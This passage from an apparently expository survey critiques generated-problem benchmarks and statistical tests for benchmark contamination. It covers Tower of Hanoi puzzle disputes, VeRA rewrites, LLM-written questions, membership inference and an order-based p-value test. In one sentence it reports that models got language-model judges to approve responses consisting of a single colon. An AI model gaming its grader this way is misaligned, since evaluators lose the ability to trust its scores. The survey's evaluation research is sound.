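Evaluators can measure difficulty directly by running existing systems on the problems. CASC, a long-running contest for automatic theorem provers, rates each problem from 0 (easy) to 1 (unsolved), based on how earlier systems performed. *The CADE ATP System Competition* gives the contest's rules, which favor problems rated between 0.21 and 0.99. This avoids problems that nearly every system can solve or that none can, though the ratings need updating as systems improve.

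Stojanovski and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply when they moved from easy to hard settings. For OpenAI's o3-mini, a 2025 model, it fell by 71.9% on code tasks and 33.8% on graph tasks. They suggest that models may be applying memorized solution patterns instead of reasoning robustly. But small errors that accumulate can also cause steep drops. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 10 steps correctly about 90% of the time, and 100 steps only 37% of the time. A drop on longer problems therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

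### Lucky guesses and repeated problems

In the subset example, a random nonempty subset passes 4 times in 63, or 6.3% of the time. Guessing only pairs and triples raises this to 4 in 35, or 11%. If the evaluator allows ten random guesses per problem from all 63 subsets and counts any success, the chance of passing is 48%. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the guessing rate for the number of attempts allowed.

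Larger problems can have much lower guessing rates. With 20 numbers up to 100, about 0.3% of subsets are correct, and with numbers up to a million the rate is usually around one in a million. A solver can also make an educated guess. Many mathematics competition problems have an answer that is easy to guess from small cases but hard to prove, and an automatic checker checks only the answer, not the proof that a human grader would read. vEnhance (2024) explains in *FrontierMath* that the benchmark's organizers firmly rejected problems whose answers seemed guessable in this way. They could still ask serious questions with short answers, because an AI system can run a long computation that would be impossible by hand.

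Generated problems can also repeat. One of Stojanovski and colleagues' tasks is to spell a word backward, beginning with three-letter words. Even if any three letters counted as a word, there would be only 17,576 of them, so the claim by Stojanovski and colleagues that procedural generation ensures no two instances are identical can't be true for every setting.

The number of possible problems is often smaller than the number of seeds. There are 38,760 ways to choose six different numbers from 1 to 20. In a test with 300 random lists of six, the chance that at least two match is about 69%. Training a model on 10,000 random lists would cover about 23% of all possible ones. Evaluators can remove exact duplicates, but disguised ones are harder to spot. For instance, doubling every number and the target leaves the solution pattern unchanged.

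If CASC needs N problems in a category that has L large groups of very similar problems, it takes at most N/(L + 1) from each group. With 60 problems and five such groups, the limit would be 10 per group. CASC also shuffles the formulas and swaps parts of them where this doesn't change their meaning, so that no system benefits from a familiar layout.

### Public generators and secret seeds

An evaluator can publish the generator and checker for inspection and still keep the problems new by choosing the seeds only after the model is final. Publishing the seeds afterward, with the exact version of the code, lets anyone recreate the test. A fixed private test doesn't allow this, because its questions can't be reused once they are published.

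The range of possible seeds has to be large. If an evaluator always chose seeds between 0 and 999, a developer could generate all 1,000 problems in advance. The evaluator also shouldn't be able to try many seeds and report the set that favors a particular model. CASC addresses this by building its seed from random digits supplied by each member of the panel that oversees the contest, according to TPTP, the problem library behind it. CASC selects from a version of the library released only after the contest starts, and it gives priority to new problems until they make up half of each category.

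*PARAMETR-Bench* tests whether publishing problems raises a future model's score. Its public dataset contains the problems and correct answers for four physics tasks, using seeds 10 to 13 at the hard setting. The aim is to maximize the chance that developers will collect this material in a web crawl. A second set of seeds, with the same settings, remains private. If a later model does significantly better on the public seeds than on the private ones, it has probably trained on the published answers. The experiment had no result at publication because no new models had yet had a chance to train on the data.

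A small effect would be hard to detect because each set of seeds produces only 16 problems. There are far more grading criteria, but those within one problem depend on one another. If scores on the same task varied from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the two sets would have a standard error of about 7 points, so a gap of less than about 14 points could be chance. Finding no difference would also be hard to interpret, because the model might never have seen the data or might have forgotten it, as models did in the experiments with diluted copies.

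Comparing scores on public and private seeds also can't reveal whether a model was trained on other problems from the same generator. A developer could use the public code to produce a million training problems, which would raise both scores about equally. Secret seeds keep the test problems hidden, but testing whether the skill extends beyond the generator requires a new kind of problem.

### Abilities that are hard to test this way

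Stojanovski and colleagues acknowledge that generators are poorly suited to tasks that require creativity or extensive specialist knowledge, especially when the answer has no fixed form. A program can confirm that an essay has 800 words and mentions three given facts, but it cannot judge whether the essay is worth reading. The researchers also note that a checker may miss qualities people care about even when the answer is correct. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected working patches for poor style.

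Judgment is hard to test for a different reason. A scientist often has to decide which experiment to run next, or notice that everyone has been making a false assumption. A generator could plant a false assumption in each problem, but a model that practiced on such problems would learn to look for one, and real situations don't always contain one.

For open-ended research, the evaluator often doesn't know the right answer. In *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, Abram (2026) names the lack of reliable ground truth for novel problems as one of the main obstacles to testing scientific agents. Some discoveries, such as a formal proof or a counterexample, are still easy to check. But checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving, and running a simulation doesn't show whether it includes the effect a researcher most needs to understand.

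Evaluators often use a language model as the judge for such work, which reintroduces both kinds of error. Even on mathematics problems with known answers, one judge that Gupta and Joshi discuss accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In another study, models got judges to approve responses consisting of a single colon. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one comparison, nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

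## What generated tests have shown, and where they fail

In June 2025, researchers at Apple used generated puzzles to argue that reasoning models of the time, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, failed on hard problems. One program created puzzles of any chosen size and another checked every move, but some of the puzzles had no solution.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

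*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles because scores on public mathematics tests were hard to interpret. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better on the 2025 exam. Leaked 2024 questions could explain this, but researchers cannot vary the difficulty of a fixed exam to rule out other explanations.

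One of the four puzzles was Tower of Hanoi. The model must move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, though the simulator also accepted longer solutions. In another puzzle, River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

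Shojaee and colleagues analyzed 25 attempts at each puzzle size by each model, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their output limits. The researchers concluded that the models hadn't learned a general way to solve problems, and suggested that current methods might face fundamental barriers.

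Some of the failures came from errors in the test. In River Crossing, the boat held three people whenever there were more than three pairs, which makes the puzzle impossible for six or more pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) criticizes the test for including these impossible puzzles. A model that correctly identified one as impossible would have had no valid moves to submit. A short program could have found the error, because six pairs and a boat can be arranged on two banks in only 8,192 ways.

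Output length was also a problem, since Claude and DeepSeek could write at most 64,000 tokens. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BEYONDBENCH*, estimate that writing down one Tower of Hanoi move takes about 12 tokens, which gives these lengths for the shortest solutions:

| Disks | Moves | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 12,300 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 49,100 |
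| 13 | 8,191 | 98,300 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 393,200 |

By this estimate, no model could have listed a solution for 13 or more disks. But the models began to fail at about 8 disks, where the answer would have used only about 5% of the limit.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which several models wrote a program to print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. They did so with high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, and the paper concludes that their reasoning was intact. The test doesn't establish that, because the program is a standard textbook exercise, and a model could write it from memory yet still be unable to carry out hundreds of moves correctly. Of the four models the paper names, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in Apple's main tests.

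The paper's other, better argument is that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but each is easy to work out, while a much shorter puzzle may offer many choices at every step. Shojaee and colleagues partly agree. They compare sizes only within the same type of puzzle, and they suggest that large River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web and so unfamiliar to models.

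Two of Apple's results hold despite these objections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves, and typically made its first mistake after about four moves. Models also began failing Tower of Hanoi at about the same size even when the prompt gave them the algorithm and they only had to follow it.

Accumulated small errors could also explain the drop, as with Reasoning Gym's harder settings, so these failures don't show that reasoning breaks down at some threshold. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would solve the 8-disk puzzle only 8% of the time. The results are good evidence that reasoning models from early 2025 were unreliable at long exact procedures without tools, but poor evidence about what later models could do.

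### BeyondBench: many puzzles and many models

BeyondBench addresses both faults. Before using a problem, it runs a solver to confirm that a solution exists, and it makes problems smaller if the answer might not fit within a model's output limit. The benchmark has 44 tasks in three suites. The easy suite covers skills such as arithmetic and sorting, the medium suite covers number sequences, and the hard suite includes Sudoku, graph coloring and logic grids. The medium and hard suites together have 117 variations.

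Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table gives percent accuracy for some of them. Only the GPT-5 models have separate results with and without tools such as code execution.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with tools | 97.3 | 81.6 | 71.8 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5, without tools | 88.4 | 61.6 | 50.3 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5 nano, with tools | 96.2 | 80.0 | 69.9 | 82.0 |
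| GPT-5 nano, without tools | 58.3 | 33.6 | 22.3 | 38.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open weights) | 93.5 | 75.1 | 59.6 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.2 | 77.2 | 56.4 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open weights) | 74.6 | 46.7 | 26.9 | 49.4 |

Tools made a larger difference than most other factors in the study by Srivastava and colleagues. They report that with tools, GPT-5 beat the best open model by 12 points on the hard suite, but without tools it scored 9 points lower than the open model.

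They also argue that static benchmarks overestimate reasoning, because models that score above 90% on GSM8K get only about 50% on generated tasks they call "equivalent". But those tasks include Sudoku and graph coloring, which are not equivalent to grade-school word problems, so the gap is weak evidence of contamination.

#### Does a problem need a unique solution?

BeyondBench requires each problem to have either a single solution or a complete list of solutions. It accepts any answer on the list, so it does not reject a correct answer for differing from a stored one. This requirement is stricter than necessary, because a program can check some answers without a list. One task is to place n queens on an n × n chessboard so that none attacks another. A 12 × 12 board has 14,200 solutions, but a program can check a proposed one by comparing the queens' positions. Tower of Hanoi has infinitely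 many valid move sequences if wasted moves are allowed, so a complete list is impossible.

Requiring a full list also limits the test to problems that the evaluator's own solver can search completely.

#### How many different problems are there?

Srivastava and colleagues say each task can produce more than 10¹⁵ different problems, so a model is very unlikely to have seen a given problem before. However, they count combinations of settings and random seeds, and different seeds can produce the same problem. For example, they claim more than 10¹⁸ Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but the choices they describe (3 to 12 disks, three peg labels from a set of 26 characters, and any starting arrangement) give only about 12 billion combinations. If puzzles that differ only in their peg labels count as the same, there are fewer than 800,000.

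The chance that a model has memorized one particular puzzle may still be small, but the stated guarantee doesn't hold for every task.

Two other features make the scores harder to compare. Because the program adjusts the size of problems to each model's output limit, models with different limits may face problems of different difficulty. Most models in the results, from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-5, are also recorded as following the format instructions exactly 92.00% of the time on the medium suite. Such different models are unlikely to make the same number of formatting mistakes, so the cause may be a fault in some of the problems or in the program that reads the answers.

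### VeRA: new versions of old competition problems

*VeRA* starts from existing benchmark questions, so it can compare a model's results on old and new versions of the same problem. A language model, usually GPT-5, turns each question into a text template, a generator that picks new values, and a program that computes the answer. If the original is "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob. How many remain?", the template has blanks for the names and numbers, and the program subtracts the second number from the first. The program must give the known answer for the original values.

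Converting all 1,319 GSM8K questions cost about $100, and AIME problems cost about $11 each. People with doctorates in science or mathematics solved 209 of the new competition problems without seeing the code and found no errors. The table gives average scores for 16 models from 2025, each of which answered every question five times.

| Test | Original questions | New versions | Change (points) |
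|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, less widely used) | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 |

All 16 models did worse on the new AIME versions. The paper attributes this to familiarity with the original problems. Scores dropped only on tests that were both hard and widely circulated, and the drop was twice as large for the older AIME. The same pattern appeared when Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new versions.

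Familiarity is a plausible explanation, but some of the new versions were also harder. One original problem asks about coloring the corners of an octagon, which requires considering cases with up to four corners of one color. The new version has 12 corners and requires cases with up to six. Gemini 3 Pro solved the original but made a mistake in the new version's five-corner case. Someone who had never seen either problem could do the same. The researchers measured how much the text and numbers had changed, but they acknowledge that this doesn't measure difficulty.

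The confidence intervals also leave out luck in the choice of problems. They reflect how much the 16 models differ from one another, but each AIME has only 30 problems. If the change in accuracy varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average change for one year would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. The 14-point drop for 2024 would still be clear, but the 7-point difference between the two years would have a standard error of 6.5 points and could easily be due to chance. Using three models to write the new versions doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because they all started from the same 60 problems.

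The paper proposes a better test: convert two sets of problems, one published before the models finished training and one published after. If familiarity causes the drop, scores should fall only on the older set.

Another method shows how much rewriting a problem can change its difficulty. *REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) hides a number from the original problem and gives the old answer as a fact. The apple problem might become "Alice gives 2 apples to Bob and has 3 left. How many did she start with?" On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy fell from 56.8% on the original problems to 37.5% on the reversed ones. But on AIME 2025, 14 of the 20 models did better on the reversed problems, and Gemma3-27B rose from 16.4% to 43.6%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that low starting scores and the small number of problems exaggerate such gains. The hidden numbers may also be easier to guess,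 since numbers in a problem's text are often small, while an AIME answer can be any whole number up to 999.

#### Making problems harder

*VeRA* also has a mode in which GPT-5 changes the problem itself to make it harder. GPT-5 doesn't need to solve the new problem, because a program computes the answer. On 14 problems from one 2024 AIME paper, average accuracy fell from 84.9% on the originals to 58.6% on the versions that GPT-5 ranked hardest. This made it easier to tell the best models apart. But the same process made problems from AMO-Bench, a very hard olympiad set, easier. Even on the versions ranked hardest, accuracy rose from 31.8% to 40.2%. The researchers suggest one reason: the process may turn olympiad problems that require insight into ones that a program can solve by trying every case.

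These harder problems needed more human checking than the simple rewrites. Auditors accepted only 75% of them at first, and 95% after repairs. Some answer programs mishandled special cases, and some questions had two possible readings.

GPT-5 may also have had an advantage on problems that it wrote and screened. To screen a problem, GPT-5 judged the computed answer twice and slightly wrong answers three times, and the problem passed if at least four of the five verdicts were right. This favors problems that GPT-5 can handle. GPT-5 ranked sixth of the 16 models on the original Beyond-AIME problems but first on the 500 harder versions before the audit, narrowly ahead of GPT-5.1. Gemini 3 Pro fell from first to third.

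### Training on the generator

Generating new problems doesn't protect a test from developers who train on its generator, and BeyondBench's code is public. Srivastava and colleagues respond that their guarantee covers only memorizing exact problems, and that learning general strategies from similar ones is "genuine algorithmic learning".

A model that can solve any new Sudoku has learned to solve Sudoku, whereas a model that has memorized 500 answers can only repeat them. But if a developer trained a model on a million Sudokus, its high Sudoku score is no longer evidence of reasoning in general, even if the same score from a model not trained on Sudoku would be.

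*VeRA* recommends that developers disclose any training on a family of problems. It also distinguishes several ways of holding problems back for a test, and what a high score can show depends on the method.

| Problems held back from training | Example | What a high score can show |
|---|---|---|
| New instances | New Sudokus of the same size and difficulty | Skill at the practiced kind of problem |
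| New ranges of values | Larger Sudokus than any in training | A method that also works beyond the practiced range |
| New families | Scheduling puzzles, after training on Sudoku | Skill that carries over to a different kind of problem |

Gains on new instances are the easiest to produce. In the earlier experiments, Qwen2.5 made such gains on generated arithmetic and Olmo 3 made them on MuSR mysteries. Olmo 3's gain barely carried over to a related benchmark, but its score there was near chance, so this is weak evidence about transfer.

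Zhao and colleagues found wider gains when they added reversed problems to the data for reinforcement learning. The trained models improved on several mathematics benchmarks, not just on reversed problems. But the gains were all within school and competition mathematics, and the reversed problems came from existing questions with varied content, so the result doesn't show that practice on a narrow puzzle would help as much.

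BeyondBench offers some evidence on transfer in the other direction, from mathematics to puzzles. A version of Qwen2.5-72B with extra mathematical training did better than the general version on number sequences (55.1% against 45.9%) but much worse on the hard suite (12.8% against 33.6%). Srivastava and colleagues conclude that mathematical training makes models worse at algorithms. But on the hard suite, the mathematical version followed the format instructions 78% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the general version, so it may have lost some points because of badly formatted answers rather than worse reasoning.

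### Whether the scores predict anything else

A model may do well on a generator's puzzles and poorly at useful work, even if nobody has trained it on that generator. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles are a "narrow slice" of reasoning and may not represent real-world problems or problems that require a lot of knowledge.

The scores in *VeRA* allow a rough check of whether new problems predict performance on a different test. The same 16 models also took GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Their ranking on GPQA-Diamond correlates at about 0.80 with their ranking on the original AIME 2024 problems and at about 0.82 with their ranking on the new versions. Without the two weakest models, both correlations fall to about 0.7. The generated mathematics problems predicted the science scores fairly well, but no better than the public ones. Models that are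 stronger overall tend to do better on both tests, which is probably enough to produce such correlations. GPQA-Diamond is also an exam, so these results don't establish whether either version predicts performance on useful work.

Puzzle scores may not reflect practical planning ability, because much of the work in practical planning is finding out what the constraints are and which of them matter. A generated puzzle lists them all clearly at the start. With tools, GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, came within 2 points of the full model on BeyondBench's hard suite, probably because standard programs can solve many of the puzzles.

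Puzzle results are more relevant to some uses than others. A company that needs a model to follow long procedures exactly has good reason to care about failures on Tower of Hanoi. To support broader claims, researchers would have to compare puzzle scores with results on real tasks across many models, and check whether the puzzle scores predict anything that a general measure of ability doesn't. Including very weak models in that comparison would make almost any two tests look closely related.

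### Questions written by language models

A language model can also write test questions without a program that computes the answers. This works for subjects such as medicine and law, where programs can rarely compute the right answer. The questions are new, but the answer key may be wrong.

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier et al., 2025) describes a system that writes questions from documents the user supplies. Each answer must cite passages from the document, and a program discards questions whose citations don't closely match the text. This catches invented quotations, but an answer can quote the document accurately and still be wrong.

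Trained annotators rated about 2,000 of the resulting questions on whether they were clear, sensible and answerable from the document and its citations. They judged 85% valid on average, though the rate varied with the model that wrote the questions and reached 96% for o3-mini. These ratings don't directly measure how often the answer key was right.

To test the whole system, Shashidhar and colleagues recreated seven MMLU subjects from Wikipedia pages for under $15 in total. They report that the new questions ranked models in exactly the same order as the originals. But they base this result on seven data points, which matches the number of subjects, not the eight models they tested. For individual models on individual subjects, the correlation between old and new scores was only 0.38. The recreated tests may be good enough to separate strong models from weak ones overall, but they are a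 poor guide to how well a particular model does on a single subject.

A test can rank models correctly even if many of its questions are faulty. If 15% of the questions are faulty and every model scores equally well on them, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 8.5 points, but the order stays the same. The greater danger is that the faulty questions favor some models over others. If the model that wrote the answer key made a mistake, other models that tend to make the same mistake will gain points for it.

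*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared language models as question writers. The models wrote 16,669 questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Automatic checks and another language model then removed questions that seemed ambiguous, incorrectly answered or otherwise faulty, which left 14,893. The share removed ranged from 3.5% of the questions written by GPT-5 mini to 14.1% of those written by a Qwen3 model.

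The filter removed about 4% of the questions their writers had labeled easiest and 20% of those labeled hardest. Hard questions may have more faults. But a question that most models get wrong can look like one with a wrong answer key, so the filter may also have removed some good questions.

Two people checked a sample of 146 questions, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in five (3.4%). They agreed on 97.3% of the sample, which implies that both found a fatal flaw in only one of those five. The audit therefore gives only a rough idea of the true error rate.

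Zheng and colleagues also report that when more of a writer's questions were discarded, the remaining ones tended to be worse at separating strong models from weak ones. The correlation was −0.62, but with only six writers, one that strong would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The models did not consistently do better on questions written by their own family. In the one set that included Claude, it scored 79% on its own questions and 88% on the others, perhaps because its own were harder.

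Having a second model check the answer key helps less on difficult questions. In a side study, *VeRA* tested GPT-5.2, at a low reasoning setting, on 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems. On average, the model accepted 25 of the 137 wrong answers and rejected 28 of the 58 correct ones. A system in which five copies of the model checked different aspects of each answer and debated their findings accepted three wrong answers but still rejected 21 correct ones. Checking an answer key this way would remove most of the errors, but it would also discard more than a third of the questions with correct answers.

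## How reliable are statistical tests for contamination?

A retest can show that a score is inflated, but not that the model was trained on the test. To check for such training without seeing the training data, some outsiders search public text for copies of the test. Others use contamination detectors, statistical methods that infer from a model's behavior whether it was trained on a given test.

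### Searching public text

Anyone can search the public web crawls that most developers train on. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, indexed 46 terabytes of such text so that users can look up an exact phrase in seconds. To check a benchmark, they cut each question into overlapping runs of 50 characters, each starting one word later than the last, and compute

η = (runs that appear somewhere in the corpus) / (all runs in the question)

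They call a question dirty if η is at least 80%, and clean if it is below 20%.

The results vary greatly from crawl to crawl. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public table of these rates, lists 0.7% of GSM8K questions as dirty in one 2025 crawl, 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after that. Two developers who used crawls from different months could therefore have collected very different amounts of the test.

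The rates can overstate or understate contamination. SQuAD, a reading test, reaches 40.1% in one corpus, but for reading tests Xu and colleagues search for the passage rather than the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match may only mean that the corpus includes Wikipedia. HumanEval never exceeds 0.6%, yet Baidu's ERNIE base model could reproduce nearly all its problems. Baidu must have got them from another source, or in a form that an exact search misses. The search also misses paraphrases, and a question found in a crawl may not reach a given model, because developers filter crawls before using them.

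### What a model's probabilities can reveal

Membership inference looks for signs that a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest sign is an unusually low loss, but some text is predictable even to a model that has never seen it. Min-K%, a common method, therefore uses only the least likely tokens, since even these should be fairly predictable in a memorized text. The zlib ratio instead compares the loss with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports that Min-K% works less well on paraphrases and that no single detector covers every type of contamination.

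Statistical tests are close to useless for detecting contamination of individual benchmark questions. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on one rewording of each question from four benchmarks. Five membership inference methods did no better than guessing at distinguishing those rewordings from others the model hadn't seen.

Some studies report much better results because their seen and unseen texts differ in other ways. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, took the two groups from different collections and trained a classifier to tell them apart from the text alone, without using the language model. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random seen text above a random unseen one, was 0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A detector could therefore score very well on such data without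 detecting any memorization.

### Dataset inference and CoDeC

LLM Dataset Inference tests many questions together, because a signal that is too weak to detect in one question may still show up over a thousand. An auditor computes several membership scores for the suspect questions and for a reference set that the model has never seen, then fits a simple formula that combines the scores. A t-test on questions from both sets that were not used to fit the formula then checks whether the suspect ones score as more likely to have been in the training data. The reference questions have to be of exactly the same kind as the suspect ones, or the test may pick up a difference in style.

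Auditors rarely have such a set, so Post-Hoc Dataset Inference makes one. It trains a small language model on part of the suspect text and uses it to write new endings for the rest. Because the artificial endings may be recognizable, the method trains two classifiers to tell them from the real ones, one on the text alone and the other on the text plus the membership scores. It classifies the suspect text as training data only if the second classifier does better than the first.

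CoDeC needs no reference set. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, compare the average log-probability of each item's tokens with and without another item from the same dataset in front of it:

Δ(x) = log p(x after another item) − log p(x alone)

The contamination score is the share of items for which Δ(x) is negative. An example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps the model by showing it what format and vocabulary to expect, but an example from a memorized dataset adds little and may disrupt recall. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning sign.

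On models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for the zlib ratio and 75.7% for plain loss. But many of the seen datasets were parts of large training corpora, while the unseen ones were recent benchmarks, news and websites, so they were easier to tell apart than the datasets in most audits. CoDeC also reacts to related data. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, its score was high on other MMLU questions too. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a developer trained on the test or on the benchmark's official practice questions, which is usually allowed. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove a dataset was in the training data.

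### The order test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to control false alarms without any unseen questions. Benchmark files list their questions in a particular order, and a model that trained on the file may have memorized the order as well. The auditor computes the probability that the model assigns to the whole file, then shuffles the questions m times and computes the probability of each shuffled version. The p-value is

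p = (1 + number of shuffles more likely than the published order) / (m + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles is more likely than the published order, p is 1/100.

The test assumes that the questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally probable when the benchmark's makers created the file. If a model was not trained on the file, the published order is equivalent to a random shuffle and is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 versions. The published order therefore ranks in the top 5% at most 5% of the time, regardless of the model's ability or its other training data.

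Exchangeability fails if the makers sorted the questions by topic, numbered them or put near-duplicates together, so a model might prefer that order without having seen it. Oren and colleagues suspected that exchangeability failed for at least 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files. They recommend that benchmark makers both shuffle their questions before publication and state that they did.

The basic test can't produce a p-value below 1/(m + 1), and every shuffle means running the model over the whole file again. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into shards, such as 50 groups of 20 neighboring questions, and shuffle only within each. For shard i they compute

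sᵢ = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

and use a t-test to check whether the average of the sᵢ is above zero. The published order then only has to beat the average shuffle consistently, not nearly every shuffle. The p-values can be far smaller, though they are now approximate and assume that the questions are independent draws from one population.

Oren and colleagues measured how much contamination the test can detect by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text plus ten test sets of 500 to about 1,500 questions. The test missed all three sets that appeared once in the training data and caught all seven that appeared 10 or more times, with sharded p-values below one in a billion. In a further run, it caught some sets that appeared twice, and they put the detection threshold at about four copies. In Bordt and colleagues' experiment with a model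 of similar size, four copies were enough to raise multiple-choice scores considerably, so the test could be only barely able to detect contamination that matters.

Oren and colleagues then audited four open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of widespread contamination. The smallest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of school science questions. They ran 28 such tests, not counting MMLU, which needed special treatment. If none of the models had been contaminated, the chance of at least one p-value that small would have been about 3%, so they are right to call the result borderline.

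The test detects only word-for-word copies in their original order. As Rastogi and colleagues point out, it also works only if the model processed many of the questions together during training, which doesn't happen if a developer splits the file into separate examples. A developer who wanted to cheat could defeat the test by shuffling the file. The auditor also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to whole texts, which few commercial models now provide.

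### Why membership inference can't prove training

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that most detectors can't support an accusation at all. Their concern is copyright, but the argument applies equally to benchmarks. To convince a judge, an accuser has to show that the evidence would be unlikely if the model had not trained on the text. The false positive rate is

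FPR = Pr( the test flags x | the developer trained the model without x )

where the probability is over the randomness of training. To estimate it, someone would have to train many copies of the model on the same data minus x and see how often the test flags them. Outsiders don't have the data or the training recipe, and even with both, the cost would be prohibitive.

The usual substitute is to run the test on other texts that the model can't have seen, but a low rate of flags on those texts is weak evidence of a low false positive rate for x. Zhang and colleagues imagine a case where, through luck in training, x is highly predictable to the model half the time even though the model hasn't seen it, and no other unseen text is ever predictable. Testing the other texts would suggest a false positive rate of zero, while the true rate for x is 50%.

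They examine three ways of choosing the comparison texts. An accuser can use texts written after the model's training ended, but these may mention later events or differ in style. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff date are more alike, but this comparison only works for material published near that date. Official cutoffs are also often inexact, and the developer may have collected the source in question much earlier.

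The third option is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts, but the comparison isn't fair because publication also changes the rest of the training data. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list, and a developer had removed every excerpt of her books from the training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to an alternative like "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of articles about Harry Potter.

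This last objection is more serious when someone uses a test to accuse a developer than when they use it to judge a score. If a model has learned a benchmark's answers from forum discussions, its score is inflated even if its developer never used the benchmark file. A positive test result would correctly indicate that the score is unreliable, but it would not show that the developer used the file.

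Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence:

- **A random canary.** Before publication, the data's owner picks a meaningless string at random from a large set X and hides it in the text. Later, the owner ranks all the strings in X by how predictable the model finds them. If the model has not seen the chosen string, the chance that it ranks among the top k is at most k/|X|. Because nobody discusses a meaningless string, publishing it doesn't affect the rest of the web.
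- **A watermark.** The owner uses a secret key to favor certain words throughout the text, then looks for the same preference in the model's output. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which this succeeded with watermarks in 5% of the training text, but a benchmark is normally a far smaller share than that.
- **Verbatim extraction.** A short prompt gets the model to produce a long, unpredictable passage word for word. The chance of this happening by luck is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations, which for a passage of several sentences is practically zero.

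Qwen2.5 completed more than half the MATH-500 questions from their openings, which is evidence of the last kind, as are the strongest results from OpenAI's SWE-bench probes. The order test also comes close to meeting the standard if the benchmark's makers shuffled the questions, because the published order is then a random choice from a huge number of possible orders, much like a canary. Evidence like this can show that the text reached the model, but not how it got there or whether anyone intended it.

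### How the detectors did on real benchmarks

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested LLM Dataset Inference, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference and CoDeC on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In 335 evaluations where they knew or assumed the right answer, the methods were correct 201 times (60%).

| Method | Correct | Main reason for errors |
|---|---|---|
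| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | The reference questions differed in kind from the suspect ones |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 (53%) | Benchmarks contain too little text to train a good generator |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | Seen and unseen parts of the same dataset got similar scores |

LLM Dataset Inference did well under controlled conditions. It was right in 28 of 32 cases on four parts of the Pile, an open training corpus randomly split into training and test portions. It did worse on OLMo 2, an open model trained on GSM8K's practice questions but not on those of MMLU or DROP. With each benchmark's test questions as the reference set, it correctly flagged GSM8K, but it also flagged MMLU and DROP at all three model sizes. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the practice and test questions of these benchmarks differ in difficulty or style. The method gave 12 correct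 answers out of 18, fewer than the 15 an auditor would have got by always answering "not trained". It also missed real training on the MedQA practice questions in all seven medical models.

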